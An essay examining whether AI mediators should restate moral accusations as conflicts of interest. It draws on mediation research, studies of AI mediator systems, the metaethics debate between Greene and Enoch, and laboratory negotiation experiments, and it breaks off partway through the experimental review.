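# Should AI mediators reframe moralized disputes as conflicts of interest?

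## What a moralized dispute is and what reframing does to it

In mediation, a third person with no power to impose an outcome helps the parties to a dispute reach their own agreement. Much of the mediator's work is restating what one party says, often an accusation, in words the other party can answer. If the accusation is a moral one, the mediator often restates it as something the speaker needs or wants. This is interest reframing, which redescribes a moralized dispute as a conflict of interests. A dispute is moralized when at least one party sees the other's position or character as morally wrong, not merely inconvenient. A conflict of interests here means a clash between what the parties want, not the divided loyalties of a judge or a doctor. AI systems have begun to reframe disputes this way too. It is an open question whether they should, in which disputes, and whether they should tell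 the parties.

In an invented example, a town plans to open a forty-bed homeless shelter in an empty building beside a primary school. Opponents, many of them parents, call the backers reckless with children, the backers call the opponents cruel, and by the second public meeting hardly anyone is talking about the building.

This quarrel mixes positions, interests, values and beliefs about facts. A position is what a party demands, such as "no shelter here" or "approve the site". An interest is what a party needs or wants from the outcome. The parents want a safe walk to school, and some may also want their houses to hold their price. The backers want beds before winter, near a bus line and a clinic. Values concern what is right or what matters, such as the view that a town owes shelter to people who have none, or that adults must not gamble with children's safety. Beliefs about facts include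 whether shelters bring crime to the streets around them and whether the town could afford another site. Two people with the same values could still fight bitterly because they disagree about the size of the risk.

The best-known advice on such quarrels, from Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), is to look for the interests behind each side's position. Two sides can have compatible interests even when they take opposite positions. The council cannot both approve the site and reject it, but it might put the entrance on the far street and admit guests only after the school day ends. If the parents care most about the school run and the backers care most about the opening date, each side can yield on what matters less to it, and both gain more than they would by compromising equally on every issue. Negotiation researchers call this an integrative agreement.

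The advice is easiest to follow when there is a practical concern behind the moral language. It is harder to apply to a backer who wants nothing for herself and simply thinks it wrong to turn people away in January. A mediator can say that she "wants" homeless people housed, which is loosely true. But any value can be described as a want in this way, and then the word no longer distinguishes interests from values.

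### Scarce goods and clashing values

Well before *Getting to Yes*, the sociologist Aubert distinguished two types of conflict in *Competition and dissensus* (1963). Ruiz, in *Cultura del conflicto y diversidad cultural*, sets out how they differ. In competition, both parties agree that some good is worth having, and there is too little of it. Their interests conflict only in part, so they can bargain to limit their losses. In dissensus, they disagree about the facts or about how to value a benefit or a burden. Aubert thought bargaining was poorly suited to dissensus and expected the parties to need a mediator, an arbitrator or a judge. He also thought such conflicts were more public, because the outcome of one matters for later cases of the same kind. For example, people in the next neighbourhood to face a shelter will remember how the dispute beside this school ended.

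Aubert noticed that dissensus often leads to no conflict, since people with opposed values tend to live apart and never meet. The townspeople may have disagreed for decades about what they owe the homeless, but they fought about it only when one building required a decision that binds everybody. Aubert also argued that courts turn conflicts of interest into dissensus. Before a judge, what the parties need or want stops being relevant, and they argue instead about what happened and which rule applies. Interest reframing works in the opposite direction and also leaves something out, because the mediator sets the rule aside to find out what the parties want.

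Ruiz pairs this with a similar distinction by the economist Albert Hirschman, between "more-or-less" conflicts and "either-or" conflicts. Hirschman gave abortion as an example of an either-or conflict, and suggested that an interim agreement might turn such a conflict into a more-or-less one. A one-year licence for the shelter, with a review at the end, would do that without anyone having to restate a value as a want.

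Ten years after Aubert, Druckman and Zechmeister (1973), in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, asked how conflicts of interest and disagreements over values affect each other. They defined a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences for how to distribute a scarce resource. They proposed that such a conflict intensifies when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values. They also proposed that cross-cutting loyalties dampen it, as when a parent at the school also volunteers at the soup kitchen. Introducing the article decades later, Druckman wrote that experiments support its central idea that differing values intensify conflicts over interests. If so, a mediator who can loosen the tie between the dispute over the building and the parties' values has a reason to try.

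None of these writers thought that real disputes are purely about values or purely about interests. Aubert called his distinction methodological and expected to find the two types mixed. O'Leary and Ryan (1969), in *A Study of Conflict Resolution in Criminal Justice*, brought 31 police and probation officials together for four days and examined their quarrels under four headings: dissensus, role, interests and distorted perception. They warned that the headings were "varying views of essentially the same phenomenon" and not distinct categories. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, defined a value-driven conflict by what the parties perceive to be guiding their positions, so the underlying values need not be incompatible. Tradition and sustainability can be compatible, for example, but two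 people who rank them differently may still clash over how to develop a piece of land. The shelter dispute can therefore be about both values and interests, and a mediator who picks one description is choosing what the parties will focus on.

### Four things a mediator could say

At the third meeting, the mediator could reframe the dispute as a conflict of interests by saying, "The parents want a safe walk to school. The backers want forty beds open before the cold comes. Can we find hours and an entrance that give you both?" That would give the meeting a practical problem to work on. But she would not have addressed whether the town owes anyone a bed, and neither accusation would have been withdrawn or upheld.

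O'Leary and Ryan observed a real version of this. Administrators liked to cool disputes between police and probation agencies by saying that everyone cared about law enforcement and the basic problem was a shortage of manpower. That explanation left out much of what O'Leary and Ryan found with their questionnaires. On a scale from −3 to +3, probation officials gave an average of +2.81 to the statement that policy should rely more on community treatment and less on prison, while police gave it −0.07. The sample was tiny, but it is hard to see how extra staff would have closed that gap, and O'Leary and Ryan thought such meetings usually produced an uneasy compromise that did not last. Some philosophers would nonetheless apply this approach generally, including Joshua Greene, who has proposed giving up talk of right and wrong in such disputes.

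Moral reframing, despite the similar name, is a different technique. It keeps the moral language and argues for a position in terms of the listener's own values. To opponents who put the protection of children first, the mediator might say, "Some of the people sleeping there will be children, and a few of them may be in your daughter's class." This may well move people, and researchers have tested the technique mainly as a means of persuasion. But a mediator who uses it is arguing for one side. She could make a matching case to the backers about frightened six-year-olds, but then she would be arguing for both sides, and nobody would have mentioned the entrance yet. A gentler, related technique is to ask the parties what a shared principle covers. Schuster and colleagues point out that valued principles are often ambiguous and that people can look for flexibility in how to interpret them.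 For example, the parties might find that "protecting children" includes children without homes.

She could also correct what each side believes about the other's motives, without trying to change what anyone wants or values. If she had questioned everyone beforehand, she might be able to report that most opponents would accept a shelter three streets away, and that most backers had themselves asked for a night guard. The accusations of "cruel" and "reckless" would then begin to look mistaken. This is honest only where the kinder account is true. Some opponents may want homeless people out of town altogether, and a mediator who tells people otherwise has misinformed them. Even if her correction is accurate, the building is still beside the school and the council still has to vote.

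Or she could ask outright, "What does this town owe people who have nowhere to sleep, and how much may it ask of the families next door?" An open discussion of values treats the accusations as claims about right and wrong. It doesn't settle the dispute by itself, and it can go badly. For *Between a rock and a hard place* (2021), Illes and two colleagues interviewed 19 Dutch mediators about value conflicts they had handled. One mediator said that people who suspect they must bargain over a value will refuse to yield. Another feared that exploring values in depth would have made the parties hold to them more firmly. The interviewers concluded from such remarks that a mediator should "address but not over-address" the values. In 12 of the 19 cases, the mediators described the outcome as a new norm of behaviour rather than a victory or a compromise. For instance, a Russian family agreed to warn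 their Dutch neighbours before relatives came to stay. Nineteen people's recollections are thin evidence about what works, but they suggest that a value conflict can end without anyone giving up the value.

The mediator can combine these. In experiments by Druckman's group that Illes cites, parties first discussed their conflicting values in a workshop and then negotiated over their interests. This separated the values from the resource and made the negotiation easier.

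### Where an AI mediator chooses a frame

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps two or more parties talk, understand each other or agree, without deciding for them. In most kinds of AI mediator, a designer chooses how to frame the dispute before the parties start writing.

Some AI mediators talk privately with one party before a mediation begins. Human mediators often skip this stage. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators cited in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 34% left out substantive talks before the session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases. The paper's own system leads a person through eight phases, which cover rapport, preferences, priorities, trade-offs, perspective-taking, emotions, confidence and relationships, and a closing. None of the phases is about whether somebody has done wrong. The system was tested on an imagined quarrel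 between roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. In a sample exchange, a user who would rather not dust or vacuum worries that the others will think he is avoiding work, which is a small moral charge. The system had already advised him to offer another chore in return, so that the arrangement "still feels fair", and now suggests that he name the worry openly. At the end it writes a report for the human mediator that lists the party's interests, emotional themes and points to focus on, so its framing of the dispute carries over into the mediation. In the shelter dispute, the parents' concern about "the school run" would fit such a report more easily than their charge that "these people are gambling with our children".

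Other systems take part in the dispute itself. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI-played buyer over a basketball jersey, sometimes with an AI mediator in the chat. They note that disputes, unlike ordinary deal-making, centre on a perceived wrong. Yet each side spreads 100 points over four issues (the refund, each party's negative review of the other, and apologies), and the mediator works from the resulting table. The buyer put 57 points on the refund and 13 on receiving an apology. Scoring both on the same scale makes trade-offs natural to suggest, and the AI suggested them significantly more often than novice human mediators did. One dialogue with a human mediator shows how this approach can fail. The mediator proposed a refund in exchange for the jersey, and the seller agreed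 at once. But the seller then complained of dishonest reviews, the buyer would not apologize, and the talks collapsed even though the refund was nearly settled.

An AI can also rewrite messages, or offer to write them. Bergen and Kraus mention earlier systems that rephrase hostile messages for human mediators. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, a 2025 experiment on group discussion, some participants received suggested messages from a model instructed to reinforce each person's stance "even if it is divisive". For others, the model also received the views of the rest of the group and encouraged constructive engagement. A line or two of instructions led the same model to produce quite different conversations. Reframing is also easiest to hide in rewriting. If software turns "you are reckless with children" into "I worry about safety at the school gate",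 the backers may never learn that anyone accused them of recklessness.

Joint statements can also reframe a dispute. The Habermas Machine, as Bergen and Kraus describe it, drafts candidate statements for a group discussing a social or political issue and ranks them by how well it predicts each member will like them. For the town, one candidate might be "we want both a safe school and enough beds", and another "we disagree about what we owe the homeless". A ranking by predicted approval could well favour the first, even if the second describes the meeting more accurately.

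One-to-one practice with a chatbot involves no second human party, so it is only loosely mediation, but it prepares people for the real opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers built a bot to represent a Democrat's views and told it to acknowledge what is reasonable in the other side's perspective, admit where its own side is wrong, and avoid religion and political attitudes. Users meet a fair-minded opponent but hear little about the values that divide them, so the exercise resembles correcting their beliefs about the other side's motives. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the chatbot either tried persistently to win a debate or looked for common ground "without necessarily compromising".

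AI mediators don't have to frame disputes as conflicts of interest. The basic mediator in *CC-Mediation* (2026) reads a whole cross-cultural dialogue and looks for the turn at which a disagreement over cultural values first hardens, which its designers considered the moment to step in. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) splits the mediation of online quarrels into judging and steering. The model first assesses the fairness and emotional course of a conversation, then writes messages to calm it. The designer decides whether the parties see the assessment.

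### Whether it works, whether it is accurate, whether it is fair

People who argue about interest reframing are often answering different questions. One is whether it works, which could mean that the parties sign an agreement, that the agreement is good for both, that they dislike each other less, or that the peace lasts. A mediator can achieve one of these without the others, and counting only signed agreements can miss how the parties feel about them. Schuster and colleagues report earlier findings that negotiators driven by values felt worse about their results than those driven by practical gain, even when the results were objectively similar.

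Reframing can make the description of a dispute less or more accurate. Illes opens with a man who complained to a mediator about his neighbours' noise and, as they talked, turned out to be reporting domestic violence. An agreement on quiet hours would have addressed the noise but not the violence. In other disputes, people who want money or convenience sometimes present their demands as matters of principle, and it is more accurate to describe those demands as interests. Some writers doubt that the hard cases can be reframed as conflicts of interest at all. The philosopher Räikkä quotes Joseph Carens, who held that political conflicts also include conflicts of principles, rights and ideologies, and that it is "not obvious" that compromise can settle them.

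Even an accurate, successful reframing may be unfair to somebody. If the backers are right that the town has a duty to house people, then treating their claim as one preference among others gives it too little weight before the bargaining starts. The same is true of the parents' claim if the site really is dangerous. The people who would sleep in the shelter may not be at the meeting, and a deal that satisfies everyone present could come at their expense. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) asked how to assess agreements that end a conflict but are morally troubling because they are lopsided or compromise the parties' principles. He thought this was a hard philosophical problem and said he had no solution.

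## Philosophical arguments about dropping moral language

Anyone who objects that reframing gives the backers' claim too little weight assumes that the claim could be correct, not merely heartfelt. Joshua Greene (2002) denied that any moral claim is correct in his Princeton philosophy dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*. He concluded that people should stop talking as if some were, and should instead say what they care about and what they think the facts are, without using "right" and "wrong". He meant this to apply to everyone's speech, not just to mediation, but if he is right, a mediator who drops the moral language leaves out nothing true.

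### Greene's argument

Greene argues against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. He thinks most people hold this view without having considered it. For example, someone who finds children setting fire to a cat thinks "That's wrong", and she means more than that she dislikes it or that her neighbours forbid it. She thinks it would still be wrong if the whole town approved.

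It is easy to say what would make most beliefs true. A belief in Antarctica, for example, is true if there is a large landmass at the South Pole, whether or not anyone can rule out a conspiracy of mapmakers. Greene considered several things that might make "Lying is wrong" true, including facts about the natural world and the meanings of moral words, and concluded that nothing does. He admits that he has "no knock-down argument" for this, and philosophers still defend moral realism. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) responds to a defence that Timothy Williamson published in 2025.

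If realism is false, Greene has to explain why it seems true. He attributes this to projection, in which people react emotionally to an act and experience their reaction as a property of the act. He adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that moral judgements come mostly from fast intuitions, for which people find reasons afterwards. Children pick up the local intuitions much as they do the local language. This works well in a small community where everyone has grown up with the same intuitions, but Greene thinks it works terribly once people with different upbringings have to share a set of laws.

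Two people who merely want different things can often compromise. But if each also believes that their own way is obviously how things ought to be, each has to explain why the other keeps disagreeing, and is likely to decide that the other either can't see the truth or sees it and doesn't care. A parent who finds it obvious that a shelter doesn't belong beside a playground will take a supporter's calm about the plan for recklessness. Arguing makes this worse, because when good reasons fail to persuade the other side, each takes the failure as more proof of bad character. Greene thinks both sides are nearly always wrong to see bad character in the other, since few people set out to do what they believe is evil.

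Greene's remedy is to state facts where possible and to state values openly as one's own. An opponent of capital punishment should say that she opposes it, that it deters poorly, and that courts will make mistakes nobody can undo, and "then say no more". He objects most to talk of rights, duties and obligations. Suppose friends are discussing whether a woman should tell her husband about an affair. A friend who says "He has a right to know" states a conclusion without giving a reason for it. The friend could instead say that the husband probably suspects already, and that knowing is better than wondering. Greene would tolerate "good" and "bad" when people use them to weigh effects. He would also tolerate "should" in questions such as "Should abortion be legal?", because he could find no natural English substitute for it there.

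A supporter of the shelter who took this advice would stop saying that the parents have no right to shut people out. She might instead say, "I can't accept leaving people outside in January, and the nearest free bed is thirty miles away." She would still be stating a value, labelled as her own, whereas interest reframing would turn it into a need for beds near a bus line. Greene was also advising people about their own speech, and did not discuss a mediator or software making the change for them.

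Others had proposed abolishing moral talk before Greene. He discusses Ian Hinckfuss, who argued in *The Moral Society* (1987) that belief in moral obligations breeds elitism, guilt and war, among other ills. Hinckfuss wanted people in conflict to clear up the facts, then any confusion over concepts, and then to look for a solution both could accept. Greene objected that this helps little when the parties still disagree after the facts are clear, which he thought was the usual case. Richard Garner, in *Beyond Morality* (1994), would replace morality with compassion, curiosity about what is going on, and honesty. His insistence on honesty seems to forbid secretly softening someone's accusation. As Greene reads them, neither Hinckfuss nor Garner was recommending selfishness. All three wanted to keep considering other people's interests and to drop only the belief in facts about right and wrong.

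### The evidence from diplomacy

Greene called it "an empirical matter" whether life would go better without moral language. He had little evidence about negotiation. He mentions one sociological study, from 1982, and otherwise relies on writers about diplomacy, who he concedes draw on personal experience rather than quantitative study. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, for example, blamed America's war in Vietnam on a habit of treating political questions as ethical ones. Raymond Cohen described how much Indian moralizing irritated American diplomats, one of whom said it was like negotiating with yourself.

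These stories come from people who already distrusted moralism in foreign policy, and Greene gives no example of a negotiation in which a moral appeal worked. The stories are also about governments, and a foreign minister who moralizes may be trying to please voters at home. A parent at a town meeting has less reason to do that.

Greene cites Roger Fisher, who later co-wrote *Getting to Yes*, but Fisher doesn't fully support him. In *Basic Negotiating Strategy* (1971), Fisher warned that telling an adversary what he ought to do, by our standards of fairness, is at best a diversion. But in another passage that Greene quotes, Fisher says that officials see themselves as acting legitimately, and that anyone who hopes to win them over must appeal to their own idea of what is right. This is moral reframing, so Fisher's experience is evidence only against preaching one's own morality at an opponent,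 not against moral language in general.

### Could a realist take the advice?

Much of Greene's advice does not depend on his metaphysics. The philosopher David Enoch, a committed realist, points out in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* that believing in objective morality is separate from deciding what to do about it. He thinks it quite possible that the right response to an opponent is hardly ever "I am simply right and you are simply wrong!" A parent who is certain that the site is wrong can still tactfully leave out the word "wrong" and start with the traffic and the entrance, because she wants people to listen.

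Greene's own comparison with colour suggests the same. He imagines visitors who see different colours in things that look alike to us, such as tomatoes and fire engines. If we tell them to stop at any light the colour of a tomato, there will be crashes, so sensible people would change how they give directions. Avoiding crashes would be a reason to do this even if one group did see the true colours.

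Anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts, gives a mediator reason to drop moral language only when combined with a claim about how that language affects people. John Mackie argued that ordinary moral claims are never true but was content to leave moral language much as it was. Simon Blackburn, another anti-realist whom Greene discusses, defends continuing to say that cruelty is wrong.

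The metaphysics does affect what happens to the question the parties set aside. A realist who sets it aside out of tact expects that somebody may have to return to it. Greene thinks it has no true answer, so the parties could return only to their own commitments. A realist and an anti-realist can both accept a mediator saying, "Let's leave for later whether the town owes anyone a bed, and look at the hours first." But if she says, "There's no right answer to that, so tell me what you each want", she has taken a side in a live philosophical dispute without being asked.

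On the question of accuracy, Greene and Enoch agree that moral talk aims at objective truth. Enoch tells a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach is that he doesn't like it. But if someone said she was glad she didn't grow up in a town that ran vagrants out, because she would have thought that was fine and it isn't, nobody would laugh. Enoch says this shows what moral talk aims at, but not whether any of it succeeds. Greene thinks it always fails.

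On either view, replacing "it is wrong to turn them away" with "she wants people housed" drops part of what the speaker meant. Greene is open about proposing to reform moral language. A mediator, or an AI system that rewrites messages, is less candid if it presents the new sentence as the speaker's own point in calmer words.

### Harms, benefits and rights

Greene's ranking of words favours consequentialism over deontology. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only happiness and suffering. Deontologists hold that people owe each other some things, and may not do others, even when doing otherwise would lead to better outcomes overall. They speak of "rights" and "duties", the words Greene most wants to retire.

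He defends this on practical grounds. Nearly everyone cares about suffering to some degree, so harms and benefits can serve opponents as a "common currency". Supporters and opponents of abortion can each admit that the other's policy would do some good. They may still weigh the effects differently and disagree about God, but they are discussing the same things. He argues that people who appeal to rights assume what the other side disputes. For example, people who want to ban flag-burning generally support free speech, so the quarrel is over whether to make an exception.

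This is good advice about where to start a conversation, but it doesn't follow that people should decide only by the values they share. Suppose two heirs both like money and only one of them cares about keeping the family farm. Both will understand a settlement that counts everything in money, but it will favor the heir who wants to sell. In the shelter dispute, backers can count cold nights and hospital visits as harms, and parents can count accidents and frightened children. But a backer may think the town has to take people in whatever the total harm, and a parent may think nobody is entitled to risk her child's safety for the benefit of strangers. Both could object that deciding by total harm assumes what they dispute, which is the same complaint Greene made about rights.

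Greene replies that people who talk about balancing competing rights are usually already weighing consequences. Some surely are, but a person can rank claims by how urgent they are, or by who made a promise to whom, without adding up happiness.

Greene is open about his moral view. He says in his abstract that he will promote a utilitarian framework for public questions, and he titles one section "Hurrah for Utilitarianism!" The charge of smuggling in a moral view better fits a mediator who borrows his vocabulary and believes it is neutral. An AI mediator instructed to "focus on impacts" could also bring in a utilitarian view without anyone having chosen it.

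### Enoch on when to split the difference

Enoch's argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) conflicts with Greene's at almost every point. Enoch begins with two people who want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather see a film. He argues that they should toss a coin or take turns, and that it would be wrong for either simply to insist. Under the principle he calls Impartiality, when a conflict comes from mere preferences, the parties should step back from those preferences and look for a solution that treats both people equally.

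Disagreements about facts differ from clashes of preference. In Björnsson and Francén Olinder's version of the argument, from *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, two people must defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and she shouldn't toss a coin with her partner, who wants to cut the blue one. In the moral case, two researchers disagree about whether to run an animal experiment painlessly or use a slightly cheaper method that causes the animals great pain. The researcher who objects to the pain doesn't have to toss a coin either. Enoch infers that moral disagreements are more like factual ones than like clashes of preference, and he counts this against theories that make morality depend on our attitudes.

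He was arguing about the nature of morality, but the contrast he began with applies directly to mediation. If conflicting wants call for a compromise and moral objections often don't, then restating "this is wrong" as "you would rather we didn't" makes the speaker look selfish for holding out, when before she was entitled to. If the backers merely want forty beds and the parents merely want none, twenty seems fair, but if the town owes a bed to each of forty people, twenty of them still go without. Likewise, if the site really is dangerous, the parents had no duty to accept half of the danger.

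Describing a dispute differently can't by itself change what people owe each other. If the town had the duty before the mediator spoke, it still has it afterwards. But she may change what the parties believe they owe, and therefore what they will sign.

*On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair 2014) lists conditions that Enoch places on standing firm, including that the disagreement itself must not undermine a person's justification for her view and that holding out must not have seriously problematic consequences. These conditions rule out standing firm in many real disputes. Two townspeople who have read the same thin evidence about shelters and crime may have equally good grounds for their views, in which case Enoch would have them move closer together. A long deadlock in November has consequences for anyone sleeping outdoors. On factual matters, only the person who is right and better justified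 may hold out, but both sides will assume they qualify, and the mediator usually can't tell who does.

### How much it matters, and to whom

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that conflicts of preference create a pressure to compromise that moral disagreements lack. Many conflicts of preference create no such pressure. If you own two watches and I have none and want both, you don't owe me one. They suspect that the tennis case works only because both people have already decided to spend the afternoon together. When a moral case has the same feature, the pressure to compromise returns. If two rescuers agree that saving a child matters most, and the rescue takes both of them, but they differ slightly over which way of doing it is morally better, they should toss a coin.

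Manne and Sobel think that our reactions to a disagreement depend more on how important it is than on whether it is moral. They say that two volunteers who disagree morally over whether to help struggling film-makers or give tennis lessons to troubled teenagers should compromise, because not much depends on the choice. In another example, a couple share their evening meals, and the husband wants to start eating shrimp. His wife may refuse if she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, but she may equally refuse if shrimp disgust her, since having a say over what one eats matters more than getting to eat everything one likes. Manne and Sobel say only that these cases count against Enoch if their intuitions are representative. Enoch replied to them and to two other critics in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014).

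If they are right, the word "want" is less dangerous than Enoch's contrast suggests. "The parents want their children to get to school unhurt" states a want, but no one would think of settling it by tossing a coin. The harm comes when the restatement makes something serious sound optional, as "the parents would prefer a quieter street" does. The shelter dispute also has much in common with the rescue. Most people on both sides presumably want nobody to freeze and no child to come to harm, and the town must make one decision about one building. That is a reason to give way on the hours and the entrance, but not much of a reason to give way on whether forty people sleep indoors.

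Sinclair makes a similar point in defending expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of reporting facts. He argues that people hold some attitudes much more deeply than a taste for tennis. They endorse these attitudes on reflection, resist losing them, think them very important and hope to persuade others to share them. He imagines two nations that both claim an island in the river between them. The island is central to each nation's story about itself, and no fact settles which has the better claim. He thinks both may refuse to toss a coin for it. Refusing may also give them time to think of a better idea, such as joint sovereignty.

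The island example is a problem for Greene as well as for Enoch, although Sinclair doesn't discuss Greene. Each nation can refuse to compromise without believing that it has the moral truth on its side. It can simply say, in the openly subjective terms that Greene recommends, "This matters to us more than almost anything." Greene blames stubbornness on the belief that one is right. If much of it comes from how deeply people care, removing moral language will reduce it less than he hoped.

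Björnsson and Francén Olinder give a different reason not to weigh a moral claim alongside other interests. They suggest that thinking an act is right already means thinking that it takes proper account of everyone's interests. A backer of the shelter who has thought hard about the parents' fears and still believes it should open has already counted those fears. If the mediator treats her conclusion as one want and the parents' fears as another, then looks for a compromise between them, the fears are counted twice. This explanation doesn't require moral facts, so anti-realists can accept it too. But it applies only to people who have actually weighed everyone's interests, and a furious speaker at a public meeting may not have.

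A further objection is that a dispute can affect people who take no part in the mediation. Sepielli, in a review also titled *Taking Morality Seriously*, considers two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look for its owner and the other wants to torture it. Sepielli argues that the first person can hold firm and still be impartial, because the dog is a party too and has far more at stake than either human. The people who would sleep in the shelter are in something like the dog's position if nobody has invited them to the mediation, so a compromise half-way between the parents and the backers is not half-way between everyone affected. Interest reframing can be partly defended here, because a mediator could keep to the language of interests and avoid much of the unfairness by listing the interests of people who aren't in the room. She would have to find out what those interests are, and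 an AI mediator that works only from the participants' messages will not learn about them.

### Whether the frame takes a side

Philosophers have long debated whether theories about the nature of morality have moral consequences. In an appendix to an earlier paper, *How Objectivity Matters* (2010), Enoch argues that these theories are not neutral, in the sense that adding one to someone's moral views can yield new moral conclusions. If he is right, a mediator who persuaded a meeting that morality is only preference would also have given it a new answer about who should give way. If Sinclair or Björnsson and Francén Olinder are right, that needn't follow, because an anti-realist can also explain why some people may stand firm.

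Most interest reframing doesn't go that far. "The parents want a safe walk to school" is true whatever morality turns out to be. Moral assumptions enter at the next step, when someone decides how to weigh the wants. In the jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch used to test their AI mediator, a single table assigned points to both the refund and the apology. Using such a table treats an apology owed to someone and a sum of money as things to trade at a rate. This is a moral assumption, but it doesn't require denying that there are moral truths, and a realist and an anti-realist could each accept or reject it.

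Clarke-Doane argues that even if we knew as a fact what we ought to do, that wouldn't settle what to do. A town that somehow established its duty to the homeless would still have to decide whether to act on it, and then choose a building.

### Which premises are empirical

Philosophical argument can show that replacing "is right to demand" with "wants" loses part of the meaning, and that splitting the difference is itself a moral choice, but not how either affects a room full of angry people. Greene's case for dropping moral language depends on two causal claims. The first is that belief in moral truth makes people less willing to compromise, which psychologists have since begun to study by priming people to believe in moral realism or to doubt it. The second is that changing the words changes the thinking, since Greene hoped to get rid of realist thought by starting with realist talk. But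 a parent could learn to say "I'm opposed" and still believe that the backers are monsters.

The gains from dropping moral language also have to exceed the losses. Greene wonders whether the human rights movement could have rallied support without speaking of rights, and whether parents could raise children without the word "wrong". Enoch argues that anyone who expects belief in objective morality to produce intolerance has to show that it does. He mentions Martin Luther King, whose confidence that he was right seems to have inspired his fight against bigotry.

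In mediation, the force of Enoch's worry also depends on psychology. It matters in practice only if people who hear a moral claim restated as a want become more willing to compromise on it, or more likely to think the speaker selfish for refusing. The disagreement between Greene and Sinclair about why people are stubborn also affects what a mediator should do. She should work on how people talk if they dig in because they believe they are right, but she might do better to change what is on offer if they dig in because the issue matters so much to them. Watching people negotiate over both kinds of issue would help show which explanation is correct.

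## Laboratory negotiations over values and over interests

In real disputes, people who believe they are right usually also feel strongly about the issue. Researchers can partly separate the two in a laboratory. They give every pair of negotiators the same possible gains and losses, tell some pairs that the issues express their values and others that the issues bring practical benefits, and compare the agreements.

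### The same points for different reasons

Suppose a parent and a backer of the shelter have two issues left to settle: when the shelter opens each day and how often police patrol the street outside. The parent wants late opening and frequent patrols. The backer wants early opening and no patrols, because she thinks police will frighten people away. A researcher gives each of them a private table of points. The parent earns 60 points for getting everything she wants on opening hours and 20 for getting everything she wants on patrols. The backer earns 20 for hours and 60 for patrols. If either of them gets half of what she wants on an issue, she earns half the points for it.

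| Agreement | Parent | Backer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 80 |
| Parent decides hours, backer decides patrols | 60 + 0 = 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 120 |

A pair that refuses to trade gives up 40 points, 20 on each side. The trade is an integrative agreement of the kind negotiation researchers call "logrolling". It works only because the two women rank the issues differently. If both had 60 points on hours and 20 on patrols, every full agreement would add up to 80, and they could argue only over how to share them. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* describes compromise as the best solution for both parties in that situation. Here, compromise is a missed opportunity. Neither woman can see the other's table, so they have to discover the trade by talking.

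The researcher then varies the reasons. In the values version, the parent reads that she wants late opening and patrols because adults must not gamble with children's safety. In the interests version, she reads that both measures would ease the afternoon traffic and protect the price of her house. The points are the same in both versions, so if pairs earn fewer points together in the values version, the reasons must contribute to the difference. Different researchers call the interests version a resource, utility or interest conflict.

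This table, like the one in the jersey dispute, treats a matter of conscience as something to trade at a fixed rate. The parent loses points if she won't give up the patrols, but a person who really held that value might think she had done the right thing. A low joint score means that a pair missed the trade, but it doesn't show that they should have made it.

### How values change the bargaining

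Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, compared negotiations over interests and over values under high and low time pressure. People with more time got stuck early more often. Getting stuck helped those negotiating interests, who did little to look for joint gains at the start but much more late in the session. Those negotiating values also got stuck but did not make this shift. Joint outcomes were higher for interests, and the advantage was larger under low time pressure.

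On this evidence, giving deadlocked parties more time, as mediators often do, helps mainly when they are bargaining over interests. A deadlock over values might therefore be a sensible moment to try describing the dispute differently. But Harinck and De Dreu compared people negotiating over values with people negotiating over interests. They didn't move people who were already deadlocked over values to interests, which is what a mediator would have to do.

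Values can hinder negotiation even when they are not opposed. Schuster, Majer and Trötschel (2020), in *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like*, ran two experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, in which the two sides' values merely differed. In both, participants motivated by values avoided trade-offs and offered more compromises. In the larger experiment, they also earned less, individually and jointly. They perceived a clash of values that did not exist, and this made them think worse of the agreement, the process and themselves. Telling participants about the other side's motives and priorities had no conclusive effect on how they negotiated.

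That last result suggests that a mediator may need to do more than explain each side to the other. The backer may learn exactly why the parent cares about hours and still not propose the trade.

In their 2022 experiment, Schuster and colleagues used a similar task with 253 people recruited online, most of them British. Each played the manager of a travel company that had to agree with another company on which four of twelve sites to use for new hotels. In the values version, the participant's company had a code committing it to sustainable travel, and the other company wanted to respect local customs and protect historic places. In the interests version, one company's customers liked nightlife and the other's liked seclusion. Participants saw a score for every site, with their company's top priority counting three times as much as its lowest. The other company was a simulation. It opened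 with the exact opposite of the participant's proposal, and it would accept only an agreement in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

Each participant proposed eight sites over two rounds of counter-offers. Those given the values version proposed an average of 2.68 sites that neither company preferred, compared with 1.71 for those given the interests version. But the two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure of trading, which compared the other side's gain from a participant's offers with the participant's own loss. The experiment therefore replicated only part of the 2020 result. Schuster and colleagues suspect that spotting a good trade requires more work with the scores than people do in an online study.

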